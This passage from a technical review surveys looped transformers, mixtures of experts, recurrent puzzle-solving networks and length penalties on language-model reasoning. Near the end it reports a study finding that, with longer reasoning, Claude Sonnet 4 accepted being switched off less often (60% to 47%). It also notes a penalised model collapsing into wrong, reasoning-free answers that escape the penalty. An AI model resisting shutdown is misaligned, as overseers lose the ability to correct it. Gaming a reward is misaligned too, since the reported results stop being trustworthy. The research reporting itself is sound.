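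The penalty for sharing weights may also be specific to language, since *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) reports that sharing them helps on vision tasks. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) finds that whether looping helps depends on whether parameters, data or training computation is scarce.

Schwethelm and colleagues did not find the reasoning advantage that Saunshi and colleagues reported. They trained two models on 47 billion tokens, a standard one with 1.1 billion parameters and a looped one with about 460 million that runs its loop four times. The looped model had a higher loss on the correct answers to factual questions (by 0.108), reasoning primitives (by 0.095) and maths problems (by 0.028). The two were about equal on symbol-manipulation tasks. Saunshi and colleagues trained on five times as much text and measured accuracy rather than loss, and Schwethelm and colleagues think reasoning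 tasks are too hard for models at their own scale to show a difference between the designs. The advantage of loops in reasoning is less certain than their disadvantage in storing facts until someone repeats the comparison with more training.

### Adaptive loops and memory banks

If loops help with reasoning and weights with facts, a model could combine a loop with extra storage. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) built a 12-layer model in which each layer can run several times. The stopping probabilities work as in PonderNet, but each layer outputs the average over all its passes, weighted by these probabilities. Some versions also have memory banks, lists of trained values that a layer can look up. The banks add about 10 million parameters and very little computation.

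All the models were trained on about 14 billion tokens. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer, and lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Commonsense accuracy | Commonsense bits per byte | Maths bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, once | 200 million | 47.7% | 0.859 | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 passes | 200 million | 50.1% | 0.813 | 1.687 |
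| 12 layers, up to 7 passes | 200 million | 49.8% | 0.832 | 1.659 |
| 36 layers, once | 332 million | 52.3% | 0.780 | 1.801 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 passes, memory | 210 million | 51.1% | 0.794 | 1.616 |
| 36 wider layers, once | 480 million | 53.5% | 0.749 | 1.761 |

Loops gave the largest improvement in maths, where they beat even the 36-layer model. On commonsense questions, which depend more on stored knowledge, the models with more parameters did best. Memory banks narrowed the gap, but this depended on the starting settings. When the model began with its memory almost switched off, commonsense accuracy was 47.2%, lower than with no memory.

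Commonsense bits per byte rose slightly as the maximum number of passes went from three to five to seven, which is weak evidence that more computation can do harm. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each benchmark used only 128 questions. The maths scores moved up and down over the same range of passes, and they measure the probability the model assigns to a given answer, not whether it can solve the problem.

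Frey and colleagues set the ponder cost to zero, so their experiment tests the effect of allowing more computation, not of penalising it. Even without a penalty, the early layers came to use few passes and the later layers used more. The average number of passes began to rise only once the model predicted text fairly well. Running every layer exactly three times would show whether varying the number of passes contributed anything.

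### Sparse models with the same total parameters

Mixtures of experts provide the result most favourable to the strong form. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) compares them with dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Both kinds had the same total number of parameters, so the mixtures of experts performed fewer operations per token. They still did better at the same total training computation if the design was well tuned and the share of active parameters was within a certain range.

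With equal training computation, a sparse model trains on more tokens than a dense one, so the researchers also trained sparse models by reusing the dense models' training text. This lowered performance only marginally, and the mixtures of experts still outperformed the dense models.

Reusing the text removes one explanation for the sparse models' advantage but introduces another, because these models made more passes over the same text and Kim and colleagues' results show that a few passes can be better than one. Isolating computation per input would require a comparison with a dense model trained for the same number of passes, which would need more training computation. Activating too few weights removed the advantage, which also counts against the idea that less computation is always better.

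### Repeated text

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sparse models where overfitting is severe. They compared dense models and mixtures of experts with the same number of active parameters (80 million, 200 million or 1 billion), so computation per token was about equal. At each size, they kept the total number of training tokens fixed while reducing the amount of unique text, for example by training a model 32 times on one thirty-second of the text.

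The mixtures of experts had lower held-out loss than the dense models when the text was unique. Their held-out loss began to rise noticeably at 4 repetitions, compared with 8 for the dense models, and by 32 repetitions the dense models had the lower loss. At very high repetition, training loss fell almost to zero while held-out loss rose, so the generalisation gap was growing.

The damage from repetition depended on total parameters rather than active ones. Two sparse models with 80 million active parameters had totals of 158 million and 244 million. Repetition harmed a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much, with damage between that of the two sparse models, although the dense model used 2.5 times as much computation per token. The dense model also trained on 2.5 times as much text, but a separate experiment with four times as much text per parameter produced nearly the same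 pattern of damage. Jha and colleagues mention Xue and colleagues (2023), who concluded from a single 16-expert model that parameters drive this kind of overfitting and that the number of operations is almost irrelevant.

One reason may be that each expert trains on only part of the text. If a model runs 4 of 64 experts on each token, an average expert processes one token in sixteen. Jha and colleagues found that the choice of expert became stable early in training, so when the text was repeated, each expert received almost the same small set of tokens each time. Removing one expert from a trained model also did more harm when the training text had been repeated, particularly in models with many experts.

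Weight decay made little difference at the strengths tested, up to 0.4. Dropout and similar methods worked much better. One of these masks the entire output of a layer's feed-forward part, or of its experts, for randomly chosen tokens during training, much as Huang and colleagues' image classifiers randomly skip layers. This masking hurt performance slightly when there was little repetition and helped a great deal when there was a lot, as expected of a regulariser. With strong enough masking, mixtures of experts outperformed dense models even beyond 64 repetitions. But the masking applies only in training, and the finished model uses its full computation.

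Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) ran the matching experiment on looped models in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They trained models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters for ten passes over 100 million tokens, running the middle block between 1 and 12 times. This is the closest available test of whether extra computation causes overfitting in language models.

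At every model size, held-out loss kept falling as the number of passes through the loop rose from 1 to 12, although Tian and Shen's bound allows extra passes to raise the error when data are scarce. Larger models did overfit. When the number of passes and the weight decay were fixed, held-out loss eventually rose as the parameter count grew. With more passes, this rise began at a larger parameter count.

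The best weight decay strength supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues found that larger models need stronger decay when text repeats. In Chen and colleagues' models, the best value rose from 0.4 with 6 stored layers to 1.6 with 16 or more, but hardly changed with the number of passes. If extra passes made memorisation worse, the best value should have risen with them too.

The best number of passes was about one with the smallest training budget and about seven with the largest. At the largest budget, the best model's loss was 0.11 lower than that of a one-pass model trained with the same computation. Even when Chen and colleagues tuned weight decay for each one-pass model, adding passes took less than half as much computation as adding parameters to reach the same loss.

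Chen and colleagues describe looping as a regulariser for this reason. At equal computation, however, the looped model outperforms a model with more parameters, so the useful limit is on parameters. When the two models have equal parameters, looping adds computation, and the lower loss could reflect a better fit, less overfitting or both. Among models with 8 or more layers, extra passes gave nearly the same gain at every size. This suggests a better fit, because reducing overfitting should have helped the larger models more. But the gain was greater when weight decay was weak, so looping may also reduce overfitting.

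To separate depth from weight sharing, they trained models in which each pass through the layers had its own weights. These were slightly better than looped models at the two smallest budgets and worse at the three larger ones. Weight decay stayed at 0.8 throughout the comparison, which was probably too weak for the models with more stored layers. Heavier repetition of the training data also favoured greater depth in models without shared weights, so weight sharing does not fully explain the preference for depth. When repetition was milder (four epochs of 250 million tokens), the best number of loops stayed between one and two, the same as with fresh text.

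Averaging several models is another way to add computation when data are scarce. Kim and colleagues found that averaging three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each gave a lower held-out loss than they predicted for any single model, however large. They then trained one model of that size to imitate an average of eight. It kept 83% of the improvement with an eighth of the parameters and computation per input.

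## Recurrent networks run for longer on harder problems

In looped language models, extra passes through the same weights lowered the loss on text similar to the training text. Researchers can test extrapolation with smaller recurrent networks trained on puzzles. These networks also reuse one block of layers, so after training they can be run for more iterations on problems larger than any they trained on. If less computation per input favours general rules, the extra iterations should be useless or harmful.

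### Training on small problems, testing on large ones

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) used three tasks that have easy and hard versions. In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of bits and outputs, for each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct output is 1, 1, 0, 1. The network trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and was tested on strings of 40 and 44 bits. In the maze task, the network marks the shortest path through a picture of a maze. It trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 cells and was tested on 13 × 13 mazes, and an answer counted as correct only if every pixel was right. In the chess task, the network picks the best move in a puzzle. It trained on 600,000 easy puzzles and was tested on 100,000 harder ones.

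The recurrent networks repeated a block of four layers, and the feed-forward networks used for comparison had the same layers but separate weights for each one. With 48 layers of computation, the recurrent network solved 35% of the 40-bit strings and the feed-forward network solved 23%. When the recurrent networks ran for more iterations than in training, they solved over 90% of the harder strings.

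Feed-forward networks did not benefit in the same way from more depth. Networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers fitted the training strings well, but the best result was 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, and neither came from the 528-layer network. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when run for five more iterations. The gains on chess were smaller.

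On strings and mazes, these differences did not appear in ordinary test scores. Both kinds of network solved over 99% of new 32-bit strings and over 97% of new small mazes. Extra iterations lowered the recurrent networks' scores on these problems by a few tenths of a percentage point, and helped only on problems harder than those in training.

### Keeping the answer after finding it

For each input, Schwarzschild and colleagues used the output from the iteration at which the network was most confident. They needed such a rule because the answers got worse if the network ran for too long. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this overthinking. It happens mostly in iterations beyond the number used in training, whereas in Kaya and colleagues' image classifiers it happened in layers that had been used in training.

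Bansal and colleagues made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, gives the block the original problem at every iteration. Without recall, the network's only record of the problem is its own state, which changes at every iteration.

The other change is a progressive loss. The network runs for a random number of iterations, which training ignores, and then continues from there for a second random number. The two numbers add up to at most 30. The loss measures the error at the end. If the numbers are 12 and 7, for example, the network has 7 iterations to improve on what the first 12 produced. Because the numbers vary, the network cannot rely on behaving differently at a particular iteration, such as the fifth.

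These are the highest accuracies each network reached at any number of test iterations:

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59 × 59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, same depth as 30 iterations | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recurrent, recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Recurrent, both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

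Training still used 32-bit strings, 9 × 9 mazes and easy puzzles. The table probably understates the benefit of the two changes, because it takes each network's best number of iterations, which favours networks whose answers get worse if they run for longer. On chess, the network with both changes kept its accuracy after about 70 iterations, while the others lost accuracy.

With a cap of 30 iterations at test time, the networks could not have solved the 512-bit strings, because the last bit of the answer depends on the first bit of the input. Each iteration has about five layers, and each layer passes information only between neighbouring positions, so 30 iterations carry it across about 150 positions. The best network's performance on these strings peaked after about 240 iterations, and it needed almost 1,000 for the mazes. It also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 × 201 cells, and got only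 one pixel wrong in each of 20 others.

Networks with recall could also recover from severe disruption. Bansal and colleagues ran networks on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced each network's state with one from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the maze in their input at least 97% of the time, while networks without recall never did.

### Penalising slow answers

The same paper's appendix describes a small experiment that is directly relevant to the strong form of the hypothesis. At a reviewer's suggestion, Bansal and colleagues penalised running time by training networks with a loss that gave more weight to later iterations. This penalty differs in form from the ponder cost in Adaptive Computation Time, but it also favours quick solutions.

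The penalised networks extrapolated less well, solving 72% of the 512-bit strings compared with 97% for the best networks without the penalty. On mazes, they had over 99% accuracy in training and solved 93.8% of the 33 × 33 mazes, but none of the 59 × 59 ones. They therefore learned the task and extrapolated moderately, and the penalty did harm only on much larger problems. Bansal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and a weaker penalty might have done less damage.

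### Final states that do not depend on the start

A network can safely run for longer if its state settles on the right answer and stays there. Repeatedly adding 1 to a number gives a result that depends on the starting number and the number of steps. If each step adds 1 and then halves the result, the number approaches 1 wherever it starts. Starting from 9 gives 5, 3, 2 and 1.5, and starting from 0 gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so extra steps only bring the number closer to 1. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a network path independent if, for a given input, it ends up with the same behaviour wherever its state starts.

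They measured this by running a network on the same input from its usual starting state and from the final states of other inputs. A score of 1 means the resulting states all pointed in the same direction. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, and one with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. On 64-bit strings, a network with a score of 0.99 solved 100%, and one with a score of 0.62 solved 67%. The researchers then searched for starting states that would make each network fail. Accuracy fell to zero for the two networks with low scores and stayed at 100% for the other two.

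Some other property could have caused both the high scores and the high accuracy, so Anil and colleagues changed path independence directly by retraining 12 networks on the prefix-sum task. Starting some examples from random states or varying the number of iterations raised both path independence and accuracy. Penalising the networks for reaching the same state from different starts lowered both. Varying the number of iterations trains the network to give a good answer at many stopping points, which is also how Banino and colleagues explain some of PonderNet's benefit. It does not reduce computation at test time.

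Path independence is not sufficient, because a network can also settle reliably on a wrong answer. *DART* (2026) describes a method that keeps the recurrent design and changes only the training. It attributes the difficulty of extrapolation to a severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions.

### Access to the input

The rule that adds 1 and halves the result also shows why recall matters. Its result approaches 1 whatever the input, so it cannot give different answers to different inputs. If the rule adds the input instead of 1, the result approaches the input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of looped networks.

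Without recall, the input affects only the starting state. Labovich proves that, for almost every setting of the weights, such a network's resting states are isolated points, so the input can only select one of them. Training can hardly teach the network to select well, because the input's influence on the final state shrinks exponentially as the network settles. With recall, the resting state can vary smoothly with the input.

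Labovich trained one-layer looped transformers for at most 30 iterations and tested them with 500. The comparison networks had 15 layers with separate weights, and about ten times as many parameters. These are the best average accuracies on hard problems across several designs and learning rates:

| Network | 512-bit strings | Hard Sudoku | Hard chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, recall | 99.9% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
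| Looped, no recall | 0% | 8.5% | 17.2% |
| 15 separate layers | not tested | 0.2% | 40.5% |

Looping with recall helped even on Sudoku puzzles as easy as those in training, where the looped network solved 57.8% and the 15-layer network solved 3.9%. On chess, the 15-layer network did almost as well as the looped one with far less computation. Labovich describes chess as the least naturally iterative of the three tasks, so repeated steps may help less there.

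Networks with recall did not always reach a stable state. Rescaling the state after each step, which makes settling easier, raised the best score on hard Sudoku from 21.3% to 34.7%. But more accurate networks did not always settle more often. In a check on five puzzles per network, a network that solved 37% of hard puzzles settled on only two of the five, while one that solved 21% settled on all five.

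### How many iterations to use in training

Researchers also have to decide how many iterations to allow during training. Fan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, set the number according to the length of each example. To find whether a string has an odd number of 1s (its parity), for instance, a network can process one bit per iteration, so a 20-bit string gets 20 iterations. The loss depends only on the final answer, so the researchers have to supply the number of steps but not the steps themselves. At test time, they can use the same rule or let the network run and take its most confident answer. These networks handled longer inputs than ordinary transformers did on tasks such as parity and binary addition.

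Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues object in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) that in practice nobody may know the right number of steps. They trained looped transformers to follow chains of facts, as in a question about the spouse of a song's performer. The facts were artificial, and the network had to give the final answer without writing out the intermediate ones. Some networks used the same number of iterations for every example. For others, the number varied at random between two and eight, averaging about four.

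When trained on chains of up to 12 facts, networks with a fixed six iterations could extrapolate to 14 facts, and those with a fixed eight could extrapolate to 19. Networks trained with a varying number of iterations also reached 19, with about half the computation on average during training. When longer chains were added to the training as the networks learned shorter ones, those with varying iterations learned longer chains than any with a fixed number. They were also better at keeping their answers when run for too many iterations.

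Here, networks trained with four or fewer iterations gained nothing from extra iterations at test time. In a later experiment, Kohli and colleagues raised the maximum number of training iterations from 8 to 12 and 16 while varying the number of iterations, but found no consistent improvement in how far the networks could extrapolate relative to the longest chain they had learned. Extra test iterations also eventually stopped helping, and recall, which had fixed this problem for mazes, did not fix it here.

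High extrapolation scores can be misleading. On an earlier version of their dataset, networks trained on chains of up to 40 facts guessed the answer from the last few links, which takes much less computation than following the whole chain. This made them seem able to handle chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues changed the facts so that this shortcut no longer worked.

### What a limit on training iterations does

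In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the training limit determines how much work the network learns to do in each iteration. In their main task, each item in a list is a way of reordering four objects, and the network must give the combined effect of all the items up to each position. The networks trained on lists of up to 32 items and learned to work through the list from the start, at a steady speed that the training limit determined almost exactly.

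| Training iterations for n items | Items solved per iteration | Share of a 64-item list solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 | 55% |
| n | 1.00 | 98% |
| n/2 | 2.00 | 19% |
| n/4 | 4.00 | 0% |

In the last column, each network had 2.5 times as many iterations as its training rule would allow for 64 items. The networks with tight limits still failed with these extra iterations because they had learned faster methods that broke down on longer lists. A possible reason is that each step of a faster method has to cover more cases. There are 24 ways to reorder four objects, so combining the running result with one more item involves 24 × 24 = 576 cases. Combining it with four more items at once involves almost 8 million, unless the network splits the step into smaller parts.

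The loosest limit did worse than one iteration per item, so allowing more computation in training does not always help. Each row also comes from only two or four runs. But the results for tight limits are the opposite of what the strong form predicts.

A network trained with a tight limit on iterations can also benefit from running longer on inputs of familiar length. In a group of networks trained with eight iterations for 32 items, average accuracy per position was 69% with eight test iterations, 97% with 16 and 78% with 48. Stopping early helped, but only after about twice as many iterations as in training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest setting the number of iterations to the input's length divided by the number of items the network solves per iteration. This rule gives longer inputs more computation, in line with the weak form of the hypothesis.

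They repeated the test on Schwarzschild and colleagues' 32-bit strings. When the number of training iterations grew only with the logarithm of the length, every network solved all new 32-bit strings but no 64-bit ones. With one iteration per bit, two of four networks solved every 64-bit string and at least 96% of 128-bit strings, while the other two failed at 64 bits. No network solved any 256-bit string. A higher iteration limit therefore made extrapolation possible but did not guarantee it.

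A network trained with a low limit on computation can still learn a method that extends beyond it. Some of Anil and colleagues' networks trained with only five layers of computation, starting from random states on half the examples. At that depth they did poorly even on 32-bit strings, but they solved them perfectly when allowed many more iterations. They had learned a useful step but had not been given enough steps to finish.

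Path independence did not explain which networks succeeded. In each of three settings, Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared 16 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The path-independence score was never the best predictor of accuracy on longer lists, and in one setting higher scores went with lower accuracy. The share of a 32-item list that a network finished within its training limit predicted accuracy better.

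### Sharing weights at equal computation

If more computation helps these networks extrapolate, something else must make them less likely to memorise. Weight sharing is a likely candidate, because a recurrent network has to use the same operation at every step, while a feed-forward network can learn a different one in each layer.

In Bansal and colleagues' chess experiments, the basic recurrent network solved 99.98% of its training puzzles and 92.9% of new puzzles of the same difficulty, while a feed-forward network of equal depth solved 96.9% and 83.2%. Sharing weights therefore reduced the generalisation gap from about 14 points to 7. It also improved the fit to the training data, so some of the benefit may come from easier training. About half of all the chess runs failed to fit the training data, and the averages for recurrent networks leave such runs out. But Schwarzschild and colleagues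 found a similar difference on new easy puzzles, where recurrent networks solved 92% and feed-forward networks solved 84%.

Kohli and colleagues found a larger effect when a question combined two facts that had appeared only separately in training. A block of four layers applied twice learned to answer some of these questions, and more iterations made learning faster. A network with eight separate layers, which performed the same amount of computation, never answered any, however long it trained. To find the spouse of a song's performer, that network has to retrieve the performer in its early layers and the spouse in its later layers. If a fact never appeared as the second step during training, the later layers weren't trained to store it. The looped network can use the same stored fact at either step.

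A separately trained network that applied four layers only once also failed, although it had as many weights as the looped network that succeeded. The task therefore required both shared weights and enough computation to use them twice.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues obtained more mixed results by varying how many distinct layers a 12-layer network used. These are average accuracies at each position on lists of 64 reorderings:

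| Distinct layers | Same width | Same number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 28% |
| 4 | 30% | 25% |
| 12 | 26% | 15% |

With the width fixed, separate layers did slightly better than full sharing, although they had about ten times as many parameters. With the parameter count fixed, they did worse, but they also had to be narrower. In both cases, partial sharing did better than full sharing. On a harder task with 60 possible reorderings, networks with three or more distinct layers did no better than chance when parameter counts were equal, but wider ones learned something. Sharing is evidently not the only thing that matters, and its benefit depends on what the researchers hold constant.

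### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) tests fewer weights and fewer repetitions separately, using the Tiny Recursive Model. The model was trained on about 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles and altered copies of them, a dataset small enough for overfitting to be a serious problem. It keeps a draft answer and a separate working state. It updates the working state several times, revises the answer once, and then repeats both steps. Every update uses the same small network.

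The following versions differ in the number of distinct layers and the number of repetitions. The second column shows how many layers run in one full cycle of rounds, and the model goes through several cycles on each puzzle.

| Version | Layers run per cycle | Parameters | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 6 updates per round, 3 rounds | 42 | 5 million | 87.4% |
| 4 layers, 3 updates per round, 3 rounds | 48 | 10 million | 79.5% |
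| 2 layers, 2 updates per round, 2 rounds | 12 | 5 million | 73.7% |

Doubling the number of distinct layers at roughly equal computation lowered accuracy by 8 points, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting. Cutting computation while keeping the same parameters lowered it by 14 points. Using separate networks for the working state and the answer, which also doubled the parameters, reduced accuracy to 82.4%. Limiting parameters, rather than computation, helped here, as in Chen and colleagues' language models trained on repeated text. The table has only one score per version, so smaller differences than these could be due to chance.

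Labovich points out that the model was tested on problems like those in training, with the same depth of recursion. The results are therefore evidence about ordinary generalisation, and do not show whether the model could extrapolate to harder puzzles by running for longer.

These scores are no longer the best for small models. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) reports 91.4% on the same Sudoku benchmark, with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, and 93.1% on a benchmark of hard mazes, where the Tiny Recursive Model had scored about 85%. Its model proposes an answer with an ordinary transformer, then refines it with a looped block until the state almost stops changing. Earlier recursive models often got worse when made larger, but this one improved, so the advantage of very small networks on these puzzles may depend on the design of the loop.

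## Limits on reasoning length in language models

Language models can use more computation on an input by writing out their reasoning before they answer, just as recurrent networks do by repeating a block of layers. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token, so 4,000 tokens of reasoning take about 56 trillion operations and 2,800 take about 39 trillion. Every token passes through the same weights, so longer reasoning increases the computation per input without adding parameters.

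*s1* (2025) measures computation at inference in reasoning tokens. Token count is a less reliable measure of the number of reasoning steps. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can add several numbers without writing out the calculation, so a shorter answer does not always leave out a step.

### Caps and penalties

Engineers can limit reasoning at inference by cutting it off after a set number of tokens, asking for less of it in the prompt, or choosing a lower effort setting. Like adding an early exit to a finished network, these methods leave the weights unchanged. A length penalty acts during reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The penalty can therefore change what the model learns, as the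 ponder cost in Adaptive Computation Time can.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a correct answer a reward of

1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers to the same question. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

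Suppose a model gives two correct answers to a question, one of 3,000 tokens and one of 5,000. The mean length is 4,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000, so the sigmoid σ is 0.27 for the short answer and 0.73 for the long one. With α = 0.2, the rewards are 0.95 and 0.85. Training compares each reward with the average reward of the other answers, so it makes the short answer more likely and the long one less likely.

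If the model also gave two wrong answers, the long answer would be compared with an average reward of only 0.32 for the other answers, and training would make both correct answers more likely. The penalty therefore discourages long answers mainly on questions that the model already gets right reliably. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simpler penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward for a correct answer. This penalty reduces the reward more on hard questions, where correct answers tend to be longer.

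### Accuracy at different penalty strengths

Arora and Zanette trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on 3,200 maths problems, with penalty strengths (α) from 0 to 0.4. On the training problems, stronger penalties led to shorter answers and lower accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same as before training under penalties that halved answer length, and rose under weaker ones.

On new problems, the 7-billion-parameter model with α = 0.1 used 30% fewer tokens than the original model on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, and its accuracy was about 1% lower. On AIME 2024, a much harder contest, α = 0.2 cut the original model's average answer from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and its accuracy by about 2%. Compared with reinforcement learning without a penalty, α = 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on GSM8K's school problems but by only 22% on AIME.

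These results show no clear sign that the penalty acted as a regulariser. There was probably little overfitting to prevent, because training ran for 100 steps of 32 problems, which covered the 3,200 problems only about once.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that some length penalties improved accuracy. They trained three small models without a penalty and with several kinds of penalty at a range of strengths. In many tests, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. With its best penalty, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 using about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% using over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

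The gains did not extend to every model or to the hardest problems. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did as well or slightly better without a penalty. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the maths tests, both models' accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger one.

Nohara and colleagues also asked each question 16 or 64 times and recorded the most common answer. As reasoning got longer, this answer was right more often, even where the accuracy of single answers fell. Suppose that with short reasoning the most common answer is right on six questions out of ten, and the model gives it 95% of the time. With long reasoning it is right on eight, but the model gives it only 65% of the time. If all the other answers are wrong, single answers are right 57% of the time with short reasoning and 52% with long, while a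 vote over many answers scores 60% and 80%. Where short reasoning made single answers more accurate, it did so by making them more consistent, even though the most common answer was right less often.

The form of the penalty matters as well as its strength. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares versions of one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with the same rewards for correct answers and good steps but different penalties:

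| Penalty | AIME 2024 | Science questions | Programming | Average of six tests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 35.6% | 18.9% | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Static, per step | 25.2% | 35.8% | 18.3% | 42.7% | 2,930 |
| Uniform | 32.9% | 36.4% | 18.7% | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| Adaptive | 34.0% | 36.9% | 19.8% | 46.5% | 4,367 |

The static penalty shortened answers the most and lowered the AIME 2024 score by 7 points, but barely changed scores on science questions. The adaptive penalty removed a third of the tokens and raised the average score by 0.8 points, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) likewise reports that an adaptive penalty made answers much shorter and left rewards during training about the same.

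Some of the text that penalties remove seems to be a by-product of reinforcement learning. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that answers kept getting longer during training without length control, even on questions the model already answered correctly on the first attempt.

### Other subjects and excessive penalties

A penalty applied only to maths problems can shorten answers in other subjects too. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, sampled eight answers to each problem. They penalised length only if all eight were correct, and only in answers longer than the median. These are the changes for a model with 7 billion parameters:

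| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | −1.7 | −32% |
| MATH500 | −0.8 | −42% |
| Science questions | −0.4 | −35% |
| General knowledge | +1.1 | −33% |
| Programming | +3.7 | −32% |
| Logic puzzles | −1.3 | −22% |

Li and colleagues trace the gain in programming to the test's length limit rather than to better generalisation. About 18% of the programs that had been cut off for being too long now fitted and received full credit. The other changes are small and go in both directions. The comparison is with the model before this training, so it does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of further training.

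When Li and colleagues continued the penalised training for too long, accuracy collapsed and the model gave wrong answers with no reasoning. Their rule lets a model avoid the length penalty on a question by getting it wrong.

A length penalty that is too strong can also raise a model's reward while lowering its accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training a model with 1 billion parameters to maximise a reward of 1 point for a correct answer, minus 0.005 points per token whether or not the answer was correct. Before this training, the model solved 53.9% of GSM8K problems with an average of 78 tokens, for an average reward of about 0.15. After 50 training steps, it solved 35.6% with an average of 29 tokens, and its average reward rose to 0.21. On a harder set of problems, unlike those in training, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1%. The original answers were already short,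 so the penalty probably removed reasoning steps that the model needed.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. In one family of tasks, the model has to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code. In the second, it has to predict a student's grade from facts such as sleep, stress and hours of study. The third consists of logic puzzles in which the model has to work out from a list of clues which person has which job, house and so on.

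They varied the length in two ways. In the controlled setup, the prompt asked for more or less reasoning, using phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget. In the natural setup, the model chose its own length. The researchers collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. These are the main results as length increased:

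| Task | Controlled setup | Natural setup |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant maths | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable | Claude Opus 4 fell similarly; DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved | Claude Opus 4 fell less; DeepSeek R1 was stable |
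| Predicting grades, without examples | Errors grew for Claude Opus 4 and some others | Mostly flat or noisy |
| Logic puzzles | Mixed | All three models got worse |

A fourth family tested safety-related behaviour, and most of the results were flat or noisy. The clearest change was in answers to questions about being switched off. As reasoning got longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose slightly.

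Gema and colleagues designed the main tasks to expose these failures, so the results do not show how common such failures are. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate when they reasoned longer.

### Length as a cause or a symptom of error

Long answers can be wrong more often even when their length doesn't cause the errors. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more on harder questions. For example, a model might get 95% of easy questions right using 1,000 tokens, and 30% of hard ones right using 8,000. Although its long answers are wrong more often, cutting them to 1,000 tokens might lower accuracy on the hard questions to 10%. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports a strong correlation between longer answers and lower accuracy, but acknowledges that the cause could be either harder questions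 or errors introduced by the extra text.

Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) made this comparison on AIME 2024 and found that accuracy rose with length to a peak and then fell. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found a similar peak on questions that the models solved only some of the time. Length made little difference on easy questions and almost none on questions the models almost never solved.

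This comparison still does not establish that length causes the errors. A model that makes a mistake may write more as it tries to correct it, so the mistake could produce both the extra length and the wrong answer. Gema and colleagues' natural setup has this weakness. Their controlled setup largely avoids it by averaging over all the questions at each budget, so that answers containing such mistakes count at every budget. However, the prompts differed in wording as well as in the requested length, and models followed the budgets only loosely.

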